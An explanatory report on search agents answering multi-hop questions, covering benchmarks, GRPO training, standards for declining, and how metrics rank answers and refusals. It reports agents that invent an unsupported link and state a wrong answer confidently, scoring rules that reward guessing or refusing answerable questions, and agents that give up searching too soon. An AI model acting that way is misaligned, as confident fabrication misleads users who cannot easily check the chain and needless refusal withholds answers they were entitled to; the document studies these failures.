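# Reliability of search agents on multi-hop questions: overconfidence and over-refusal

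## How search agents answer multi-hop questions

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for, and when to stop and answer. It may search the web, an encyclopedia or a company's own files. Harder questions are often multi-hop, meaning that the answer depends on a chain of facts and the agent uses each fact to find the next. Each step in the chain is a hop. On these questions, agents sometimes give wrong answers with confidence and sometimes decline questions they could have answered. Researchers study the two failures together because fixing one can easily cause the other.

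### One question, step by step

The question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" takes a single hop on live Wikipedia, because the article on Cornes, an Australian sports commentator and former footballer, names his father. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which introduced the WebDetective benchmark, turned it into a three-hop question by removing the direct link. In the benchmark's closed copy of Wikipedia, an agent can discover each person in the chain only by visiting the previous person's page.

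In a good run, the agent first writes out its reasoning, which is that it needs a parent and should start with Kane's page, and then sends its first query. The page doesn't name Kane's father, but it mentions a brother, Chad Cornes. Brothers usually share a father, so the agent opens Chad's page, which names a stepmother, Nicole Cornes. Nicole's page names her husband, Graham Cornes. None of these pages states the answer, so the agent has to combine the three facts. The husband of Chad's stepmother is presumably Chad's father, and Chad's father is presumably Kane's. The agent stops searching and answers "Graham Cornes".

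Both uses of "presumably" matter because stepmothers can remarry and brothers can have different fathers. The chain therefore strongly supports the answer but doesn't prove it. An agent that required proof would refuse to answer here, and the benchmark would count that refusal as a mistake.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *BAPO*. At each step *t*, the agent produces reasoning *r*ₜ and a search action *a*ₜ, then receives the retrieved text as an observation *o*ₜ. After the last observation, it writes one more piece of reasoning and a final response *y*. The trajectory is the full record, from the first piece of reasoning to the final response. The Cornes trajectory has three rounds of reasoning, query and retrieved text, then a closing piece of reasoning and a name. Everything in the trajectory remains in the model's context as it writes, including searches that found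 nothing useful.

### Memory, retriever and budget

An agent does not have to look up links that the model already knows from training, which is called parametric knowledge. For example, an agent that already knew about Chad's family could stop after one or two pages. *Demystifying Deep Search* checks for this knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___", and gives credit for links that the model can supply from memory. When a search fails, the model can also draw plausible names from the same memory.

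The retriever takes a query and returns text. The one that Liu and colleagues use compares the query with passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns the five closest in meaning, whether or not any of them contains the answer. When a fact is missing, the agent therefore gets five passages about something similar instead of an empty result, and has to recognize that they don't contain the answer.

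Tests also differ in their search budget, the number of searches or page visits an agent may make. Liu and colleagues allow three, while WebDetective allows forty and limits the text the model can hold in view to about 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments). An agent with three searches can answer a three-hop question only if every query succeeds or it can fill the gap from memory. Refusing to answer after three searches may therefore be reasonable when the limit is three, though it would look overcautious when the limit is forty.

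### The older test sets

This research repeatedly uses four collections of questions, and newer tests either build on them or deliberately depart from them. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write roughly 113,000 questions, each based on a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, a reader must first work out that the person is Thom Yorke.

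*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. Some questions rely on rules about family relationships, much like those in the Cornes chain. For example, "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" sounds like one hop but takes two, first to his mother and then to her father.

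Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, by combining single-hop questions. For example, answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Bamboogle, the smallest of the four datasets, has 125 hand-written two-hop questions.

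Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because many earlier multi-hop questions had shortcuts. One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, which satirical novel made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The intended first hop is to identify Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person famous for a satirical novel, so a program can skip that hop and still be right. Trivedi and colleagues reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and the hops are independent, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p*ᵏ. If it can guess the last hop without the others with probability *r*, its success rate is *r* however long the chain is. At *p* = 0.8, a model that works through all the hops of a four-hop question is right about 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time does better. They therefore discarded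 pairs of questions if a trained model could still answer the second after they had blanked out the answer to the first.

Results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with either a single retrieval before answering or the full loop. The loop raised the percentage of correct answers only slightly on HotpotQA, from 49.6% to 51.5%, but more on MuSiQue, from 12.7% to 21.5%, and on Bamboogle, from 32.0% to 48.8%. Small differences on these tests deserve little weight because the test sample contained only 200 questions from each of the three large sets. *Demystifying Deep Search* calculates that a score near 50% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

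Older multi-hop datasets remain in use. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop retrieval, describes both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. It reports that 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's validation set have only two hops, so two-hop questions account for just over half of a score on that set.

Two features of these sets matter for reliability. First, the wording of a question often reveals the route to its answer. In HotpotQA's style, the Cornes question would read "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", and the agent would only have to follow the steps given. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark for browsing agents, instead hides the target behind a list of attributes. WebDetective's plain wording leaves the agent to discover the route and to judge when there is none. Second, all four sets in their standard form contain only questions with answers, so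 a refusal can never add to accuracy, the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly. Trivedi and colleagues also released a version of MuSiQue that pairs answerable questions with closely matched unanswerable ones, but most training and testing of search agents has used the answerable kind.

### How developers train search agents

A chat model can run the loop from a prompt alone, as the scores above show, but it does considerably better with training, which usually has two stages. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 5,000 trajectories from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. This teaches the smaller model to break up a question, write queries and finish with an answer. It does not show the model where its own attempts go wrong, because all the examples come from another model.

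Reinforcement learning does that part. The model now attempts questions itself, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rule is normally an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. In the simplest version, a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Liu and colleagues skip the imitation stage and use a graded version that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference and a penalty of −1 for output in the wrong format.

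Both groups use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a question with one another:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same question. Liu and colleagues use eight.
2. The scoring rule gives each attempt a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the attempt's "advantage".
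4. The algorithm changes the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, with a cap on how far one update can push.

Suppose two of the eight attempts at the Cornes question reach "Graham Cornes". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

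The method works, at least for accuracy. After Liu and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 43.0% to 59.5%. Its score on MuSiQue, which was not used in training, rose from 21.5% to 29.5%.

But the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if an agent invents a link in the chain and happens to land on the right name, training reinforces the invention along with everything else. Under the simple 1-or-0 rule, a refusal also gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so the model has no reason to admit it doesn't know rather than guess.

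### How an attempt can end

An attempt at a question has five possible endings:

- The agent gives the correct answer.
- The agent gives a wrong answer.
- The agent refuses, meaning that it withholds an answer for want of grounds. Papers also call this abstention, or simply "I don't know".
- The agent asks the user for clarification. Had the user typed only "Who is the father of Kane?", this would be the sensible response, since the name fits a great many people.
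- The agent runs through its allowed searches and stops with neither an answer nor a refusal. This is search exhaustion.

Much of the research covers only correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, with no separate category for an agent that asks a good question back. Zhang and colleagues define the final output as either an answer or a refusal, and Liu and colleagues sort every response into correct, wrong or "I don't know".

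The first of the two failures is the overconfident answer: a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent gives as if it were established, where a refusal or a low stated confidence was due. Liu and colleagues print a clear case. The question was where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. An agent that they had trained with the ordinary outcome reward searched for the director and got back passages on other films, along with one on Ralph Pappier, an Argentine director. It wrote, correctly, that the results did not mention the film, and that it would check whether Pappier had made it. The second search brought up Pappier again and still nothing about the film. At this point the agent wrote that, according to the search result, Pappier was the director. It then looked up his birthplace and answered "Shanghai, China". (The reference answer is "Italian", an odd answer to a question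 about a place, but not one that Shanghai could match.)

A second agent, which the same team had trained with an extra reward for well-placed refusals, searched once, found nothing on the film and answered "I DON'T KNOW". It had two searches left and may have stopped too soon. The first agent's second query found nothing useful, which suggests that the second agent lost little by stopping, though it could not have known this.

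The other failure is over-refusal, which means refusing a question that, by a stated standard, the agent should have answered. *Demystifying Deep Search* describes agents that give up too soon. They find that Chad is Kane's brother, never open Chad's page, and declare that the information is unavailable. Telling them to keep searching did not get them to make further progress.

In this report, "over-refusal" means that an agent declines to answer even though it had enough evidence, or could have found it. Safety research also uses the word for models that refuse harmless requests because they look dangerous. Neither overconfidence nor over-refusal, as discussed here, involves refusing on safety grounds. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer, but it declines because of what the user could do with it, and better evidence would not change that.

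Overconfident answers are much harder for users to catch than over-refusals, which are visible and leave the user free to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that the length and complexity of an agent's reasoning make it difficult for users to verify. They did not test this on users, but their own example supports it. Pappier was born in Shanghai, so someone who checked the agent's last step would find it correct. The false statement comes one step earlier, in the same tone as the true ones around it. To find it, the user would have to read the retrieved passages and notice that none of them connects Pappier with the film. This would take a few minutes for a trajectory of three searches and much longer for one of forty.

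## When a search agent should decline to answer

To call an answer overconfident or a refusal excessive, one needs a standard for when refusing is right. Researchers use three:

- The answerability standard: an agent should refuse if the question has no valid answer.
- The evidence standard: an agent should refuse if the evidence it has gathered doesn't support an answer, even though one exists.
- The ability standard: an agent should refuse if it would probably answer wrongly.

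*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of research on refusal, groups the reasons differently. It treats both unknowable answers and insufficient evidence as problems with the query, and puts the model's chance of error under a separate heading. For search agents, it makes sense to keep unknowable answers and missing evidence apart, because another search may find the missing evidence but can't make an unknowable answer known.

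### No valid answer

A question can lack a valid answer because nobody knows the fact (how many words Abraham Lincoln spoke in his life), because it assumes something false (the year Thom Yorke won Wimbledon), or because it leaves out a detail (the father of "Kane"). Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) use these three causes in *HopRefusalBench* to build multi-hop questions that an agent should not answer. They start with existing collections of questions that call for a refusal or a clarification, then use a language model to join each question to a chain of Wikipedia facts. This step can make a question's "should not answer" label wrong, for instance by supplying the missing detail. In a manual check, 80 of 89 sampled questions passed.

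The label describes the question, so it is the same for every agent, however well it searches. But the label can become outdated if someone discovers the unknown fact.

### Not enough evidence

Trivedi and colleagues built an early multi-hop test of the evidence standard into MuSiQue. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including those with the needed facts. To make the unanswerable version, the team picked one hop at random and made sure its answer appeared in none of the paragraphs, leaving the question unchanged. For example, if a question asked what currency is used where Billy Giles died and the chosen hop was his place of death, no paragraph would mention Belfast, but one might still say that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. A model that skips hops could still answer "pound sterling", which is true, but the test counts it as a mistake because the paragraphs no longer support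 it.

A model earns points on a pair of question versions only if it correctly judges which one it can answer. Under this stricter scoring, answer scores fell by 14 to 17 points, and the score of a model that read only one paragraph per question fell from 35.7 to 2.3. One of the researchers judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

This method works only if someone already knows the hops. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that needs neither the hops nor the right answer. A text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one that fits the question, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient.

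For multi-hop questions, the reader may combine facts but may not invent links between them. A text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The answer only has to be nearly certain. If a text says that Ali lives in Paris and took the train to Marseille, the reader can conclude that he lives in Paris, France, not Paris, Texas. The Cornes chain falls between these examples, and a strict judge might call it insufficient.

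To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model breaks the question into smaller questions, tries to answer each from the text, and then decides whether the text meets the definition. On 115 examples labelled by people, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the known answer.

The judge's verdicts on MuSiQue are harder to interpret. It found the text insufficient for 55.4% of a sample from the *answerable* version, where the paragraphs should cover every hop. Joren and colleagues had cut each text at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. Either MuSiQue's paragraphs leave more to inference than its builders intended, or the judge is too strict on multi-hop questions. The 93% figure doesn't settle which, because none of the 115 labelled examples came from MuSiQue.

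Researchers also differ on whether a model's knowledge from training counts as evidence. Joren and colleagues judge only the retrieved text, whereas *Demystifying Deep Search* counts both.

### Probably wrong

Under the ability standard, whether an agent should decline depends on its record on the question, regardless of the evidence. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 16 times with some randomness and once with its most probable answer. They then sorted the questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". The model should answer questions in the first two groups and refuse the rest. Its over-refusal rate is the share of questions in the first two groups that it refuses.

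These were simple one-hop questions. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to full search attempts, and treat a question as beyond the agent's ability if every attempt fails. These labels are noisy with few attempts. An agent that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of failing eight times in a row, and a 3% chance of failing sixteen times. The labels are also specific to one model in one set-up, so a better retriever or a larger search budget would change them.

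### Hard cases

The standards agree on easy cases. The table applies them to five harder ones.

| Case | Answerability | Evidence | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds nothing on the size of two bands, guesses which has more members, and is right | Answer | Refuse | Borderline, since a coin toss is right half the time |
| The agent reliably knows a fact from training, but every retrieved page is irrelevant | Answer | Refuse if only retrieved text counts, answer if memory counts too | Answer |
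| "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Refuse or ask, since the country and the US state both fit | Answer if the pages cover both places | Depends on which capital the answer key lists |
| The answer exists, but the search index doesn't contain it | Answer | Refuse | Refuse, unless the agent knows it from training |
| The only relevant page states a wrong answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse, if the agent keeps repeating the error |

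In practice, the most disagreement has been over whether an agent should decline when it could answer correctly but every page it retrieved is irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues observed models refusing in this situation and call it over-refusal. A judge that looked only at the retrieved text would approve of the same refusals. Neither assessment is mistaken, because Zhou and colleagues consider whether the model would have been right, while the judge considers whether a reader could check the answer against the pages.

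The Georgia question shows a problem with the definition of sufficient context. Joren and colleagues say that a text must resolve the ambiguity, but in their own example, a text about two people called Mia, one who plays basketball and one who plays volleyball, is sufficient because it covers whichever Mia the user meant. By that reasoning, pages naming Tbilisi and Atlanta are also sufficient, although an agent that gave one city without mentioning the ambiguity would mislead users who meant the other Georgia.

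In the fourth case, the agent can't easily tell why its search failed. An agent searching a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the winner of the 2022 World Cup finds nothing useful, much as it would if nobody knew the answer. It could soundly decline by saying that it couldn't find the answer, but it would be false to say that the answer is unknown.

No single standard for when to decline suits every purpose. A correct answer without a source may satisfy someone doing a crossword, but it is of little use to someone who has to cite a source. A refusal rate therefore means little unless readers know which standard the researchers applied, and two papers that both report "over-refusal" may be counting different things.

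### Acting on a check of the evidence

An agent that strictly followed the evidence standard would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that the best models they tested, all from 2024, were right 35% to 62% of the time when the judge had found the text insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions or questions with two options. In other cases, the text contained one link and the model could supply the next, or the judge was wrong. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers.

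The loss depends heavily on the questions. Joren and colleagues chose difficult, text-dependent examples for human labelling. When the text was insufficient, five models answered only 8% to 23% of these examples correctly, refused to answer 50% to 73%, and answered 15% to 40% incorrectly. These percentages are rough because there were only 52 such examples.

When the text was sufficient to answer the question, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini's failures were mostly wrong answers and Claude's were mostly refusals. Gemini was right on 84.1% of questions, wrong on 14.3% and refused 1.6%. Claude was right on 85.7%, wrong on 3.2% and refused 11.1%.

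Retrieved text also made models refuse less often. Claude's refusal rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, since the text often contains the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, which suggests that retrieval made them too likely to answer.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the evidence and ability standards instead of choosing between them. Their method has three steps:

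1. A smaller judge model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is right. For models they could run cheaply, the researchers sampled 20 answers and asked the model repeatedly whether each was correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to past results, turns the label and the probability into a single score. The system refuses if the score is below a chosen cut-off.

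Raising the cut-off produces more refusals and, if the score predicts correctness well, a higher share of correct answers among those that remain. Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own probability raised that share by more than 10% for Gemma 27B, a smaller open model, on HotpotQA when it answered only the highest-scoring questions. Gemini gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, where it was right only 18.4% of the time, the regression gave the sufficiency label zero weight.

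Training a model to refuse by itself worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the text was insufficient. The refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers alone removed refusals entirely, so the 400 replacements helped a little, but not nearly enough to offset the other 1,600 examples.

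Qiu, Han and Huang (*SURE-RAG*, 2026) check the specific answer a system proposes and decide whether the passages support it, contradict it or are insufficient. They argue that a checker has to judge the passages as a set. In the *Winds of the Pampas* example, a checker that scored each passage separately and kept the highest score would approve "Shanghai" based only on a passage about Pappier's birthplace.

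In SURE-RAG, a small language model scores each passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral. A logistic regression then combines these scores with measures of how much the passages disagree and how uncertain the retriever was. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 4,026 examples made from HotpotQA by removing or replacing evidence, or by changing the answer. SURE-RAG reached a macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three verdicts equally) of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for averaging the separate passage scores and 0.73 for GPT-4o as judge. A model that read all the passages together reached 0.89, so most of the benefit seems to come from assessing the passages as a set, whatever the method. SURE-RAG's main advantage over that model is that a person can inspect the measures behind each verdict.

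SURE-RAG helped decide which questions to answer only when the system answered relatively few of them. When the system answered 30% of questions, 16.4% of its answers were unsupported, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 70%, more than half the answers were unsupported under both methods. SURE-RAG also did much worse than GPT-4o at spotting bad answers in HaluBench, an outside test of made-up claims, scoring 0.33 against 0.74. A checker trained to detect deliberately removed evidence may miss the errors that systems make on their own.

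### A best guess or a refusal

All three standards treat answering and refusing as the only choices. An agent could instead always give its best guess with an honest probability. The argument that this is never worse than refusing has four premises:

1. The probability is honest: of the answers that the agent gives at 40%, about 40% are right.
2. A user who has the guess and its probability can turn them into a refusal by ignoring anything below a chosen cut-off. A user who has only the refusal can't recover the guess.
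3. The user acts on the information in whatever way best serves their own goals.
4. Throwing information away never helps such a user.

The fourth premise is a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. As *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) puts it, adding noise to a signal can't raise a rational user's expected benefit, whatever the decision. So a guess with an honestly stated probability is worth at least as much as a refusal to every user who meets the third premise, and it is worth more to some of them because users differ in how much an error harms them.

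Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth −*λ*, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting on an answer that has probability *p* of being correct is worthwhile if *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ* is above zero, so *p* must exceed *λ*/(1 + *λ*). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) derives the same cut-off. It is 20% for a quiz player with *λ* = 0.25 and 90% for a lawyer with *λ* = 9. An agent that refuses below 50% and answers without qualification above it serves neither user well. It withholds a 40% guess that is worth 0.25 on average to the quiz player, and it gives the lawyer a 60% answer that is worth −3 on average.

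The usual reply is that the first premise is false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the confidence models state in words is often too high. If an agent states 80% confidence in an answer that has a 40% chance of being correct, a user with *λ* = 1 will act on it and lose 0.2 on average, whereas a refusal would have lost nothing. Blackwell's comparison does not rule out this loss, because *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it only to perfectly calibrated predictions.

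An agent that misjudges its chances of being right will also refuse the wrong questions, so unreliable probabilities justify refusal only if the agent's decisions to refuse are more reliable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) provides some evidence that refusals are informative. In all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, models refused more often on questions they had answered wrongly than on those they had answered correctly. That doesn't show that refusals are more reliable than probabilities. Developers can also compare an agent's scores with its past results and set the cut-off for refusal accordingly, as Joren and colleagues did, but a user who sees only a single "80%" can't.

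A second objection, to the third premise, is that people don't always act on a caveat as they should. Someone who copies down any name the agent produces is better off with a refusal than with a guess that has a 40% chance of being right. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) argues more generally that Blackwell's guarantee can fail when users follow a fixed rule instead of the best one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring calibration is often not enough, since the risk depends on what people do with the answer.

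*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews user studies suggesting that people notice caveats but gain little from them. In one study, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones, but their decisions got no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another, hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate. These findings weaken the case for guessing, but they don't show that refusing would have led to better decisions.

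The second premise also has a weakness, because a refusal can contain more than "I don't know". An agent that says "I found no page naming the film's director" tells the user where to look next, which "Shanghai, 10%" does not. If a question has a false premise, such as asking what year Thom Yorke won Wimbledon, the whole value of the reply is in explaining that he never did. Giving a year with a probability, however low, would not tell the user that.

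The sensible response to these objections is to combine declining with answering. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), from Google Research, recommends that models express uncertainty instead of either answering without qualification or staying silent, since silence withholds useful information. One of the prompts tested in *I-CALM* (2026) has the model say "I don't know" and then give its best guess with a confidence between 0 and 1. Putting the refusal first means that even hurried users see it, and careful users can still use the guess.

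Most benchmarks have no category for such a reply. Wen and colleagues call it partial abstention and allow for degrees of refusal, but they note that some systems use a cut-off to class every response as either a refusal or an answer. The judge that Xie and colleagues use counts a response as a hallucination if it discusses uncertainty but still answers an unanswerable question as though it were valid. An agent that wrote "I don't know, but perhaps 1997" could therefore get the same mark as one that wrote "1997".

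## Scoring correct answers, errors and refusals together

An agent's test results begin as counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Researchers then boil the counts down to one or two numbers, and their choice of numbers can decide which agent looks best. Suppose that three agents attempt the same 100 questions, all of which have answers:

| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Precision | Refusal rate |
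|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 55% | 0% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 71% | 30% |
| C | 35 | 5 | 60 | 35% | 88% | 60% |

Accuracy is correct answers divided by all questions, and precision is correct answers divided by the questions the agent answered. The refusal rate is refusals divided by all questions.

A has the highest accuracy, but this measure doesn't reveal overconfidence or over-refusal because errors and refusals both score zero. A would have the same accuracy if it had refused the 45 questions it got wrong. An agent that answered every question and got 65 wrong would also score 35%, so C's score doesn't show that it may have withheld answers it could have given.

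Precision reverses the order, but an agent can easily inflate it by refusing questions it is unsure of. An agent that answers only the question it is surest of, and gets it right, has a precision of 100%.

### Good and bad refusals

The refusal rate doesn't show whether the agent refused the right questions. To find out, researchers have to label each question "should answer" or "should refuse" by one of the three standards: answerability, evidence or ability. Zhou and colleagues, who use the ability standard, then compare the labels with what the model did. Agent B's results might divide like this:

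| Label | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer | 46 | 6 | 8 | 60 |
| Should refuse | 4 | 14 | 22 | 40 |

The over-refusal rate is the share of "should answer" questions that the agent refused, here 8 of 60, or 13%. The proper refusal rate is the share of "should refuse" questions that it refused, here 22 of 40, or 55%. The agent can still answer some "should refuse" questions correctly, as with the four in the bottom row, because the labels depend on a cut-off applied to repeated attempts, and a model may do better or worse than the label implies when the prompt changes.

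Another agent with the same totals could have 20 of its 30 refusals in the top row. Its over-refusal rate would be 33% and its proper refusal rate 25%. Neither rate means much alone, because an agent can get a perfect over-refusal rate of 0% by never refusing, or a perfect proper refusal rate of 100% by always refusing.

Zhou and colleagues also report an "overall accuracy" that counts correct answers and proper refusals together, and B scores 72% on it. With ability labels, a model that knows nothing would score 100% by refusing every question. The measure shows how well a model's refusals match its knowledge, so a reader also needs ordinary accuracy to see how much the model knows.

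*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by labelling questions by answerability. Its benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 594 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions. The paper reports accuracy on the answerable half and the proper refusal rate on the unanswerable half. A refusal on an answerable question counts as a wrong answer, so over-refusal isn't measured separately.

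The same team also measures cost per correct response, counting proper refusals as correct. Cost is the number of tokens the model generates, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. This measure favours agents that refuse at once, since a short refusal uses very few tokens and is correct on half the benchmark. Of the nine models the team ran without search, Hermes3-3B had the lowest cost, at 133 tokens per correct response, and also the lowest accuracy on answerable questions, at 35%.

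### What the combined scores reward

Developers who train agents usually want one number to improve. Liu and colleagues used a "reliability" score to evaluate BAPO, their training method:

reliability = (1 − refusal rate) × precision + refusal rate × accuracy

They explain that the score leans towards precision when the agent rarely refuses and towards accuracy when it refuses often, which penalises "lazy" refusals. But the formula simplifies. The share of questions answered, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right, is just accuracy. So the first term always equals accuracy, and precision drops out:

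reliability = accuracy × (1 + refusal rate)

At a given accuracy, then, more refusals always mean a higher score. A lazy refusal costs the agent something only through the correct answer it might have given. To see when refusing pays, suppose the agent has a probability *p* of getting one more question right, out of *N* in total. Answering adds *p*/*N* to its expected accuracy, which the formula multiplies by (1 + refusal rate). Refusing adds 1/*N* to its refusal rate, which the formula multiplies by accuracy. Refusing therefore pays when

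*p* < accuracy / (1 + refusal rate)

For B, the cut-off is 0.50/1.30, or 38%, so B would score higher by refusing questions that it gets right a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their own training method, AWA-RL, with RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. A harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, which here gives

RA-F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × total − refused)

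RA-F1 is accuracy with each refusal counted as half a question. By the same reasoning as before, refusing raises the score when *p* is below half the current score, a cut-off of 29% for B. Since the score can't exceed 1, the cut-off can't exceed 50%. An agent tuned to RA-F1 would therefore never be cautious enough for the lawyer in the earlier example, who needed answers with a 90% chance of being right.

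A third approach subtracts a penalty of *k* from the number of correct answers for each error, then divides by the number of questions. Answering raises the expected score when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is the cut-off derived earlier for a user who loses *λ* from a wrong answer, with *k* in place of *λ*. The cut-off is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

| Score | A | B | C | Ranking |
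|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | A, B, C |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.88 | C, B, A |
| Reliability | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | B, C, A |
| RA-F1 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.50 | B, A, C |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | B and C tied, then A |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.20 | C, B, A |

The ranking changes are easiest to understand if A, B and C are the same agent at three levels of caution. From A to B, the agent withholds 30 answers, of which 5 (17%) were right. From B to C, it withholds another 30, of which 15 (50%) were right. Withholding answers raises a score only if the share that were right is below that score's cut-off. For B, Reliability and RA-F1 both have a cut-off between 17% and 50%, so both rank B first. A penalty of 1 puts the cut-off at exactly 50%, so B and C tie. A penalty of 3 puts it above 50%, so C wins.

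Under reliability and RA-F1, the cut-off below which refusing improves the score depends on the agent's record, when it should depend on how much an error harms the user. An agent that never refuses and is right 90% of the time would raise its reliability score by refusing any question it has less than a 90% chance of answering correctly. For an agent that never refuses and is right 20% of the time, the cut-off would be 20%. The weaker agent therefore has less incentive to refuse, even though its users need refusals more.

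RA-F1 can also give similar scores to agents with very different error rates. Two agents that Zhang and colleagues trained score 0.540 and 0.545, but the first answers about 13% of questions wrongly and the second about 45%. With a penalty of 1, they would score 0.29 and 0.09.

Penalties have a drawback too, because someone has to choose *k*. If it is high, refusing can score better than answering. At a penalty of 3, an agent that refused all 100 questions would score 0 and beat both A and B. But the choice is visible, and a reader who disagrees with it can recalculate the score from the accuracy and the refusal rate.

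### Does right-or-wrong grading cause guessing?

Plain accuracy is the case where *k* is zero, so the cut-off is zero too and every guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this fact to explain why models continue to state falsehoods with confidence. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model that learns from text will make some errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.
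2. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But right-or-wrong grading gives that reply nothing, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average.
3. Most influential benchmarks use this kind of grading. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may rate below a fair response that contains made-up facts.
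4. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it. Developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up encouraging guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer. Under such grading, the agent that found nothing about *Winds of the Pampas* would score no lower for naming the wrong city than for declining to answer.

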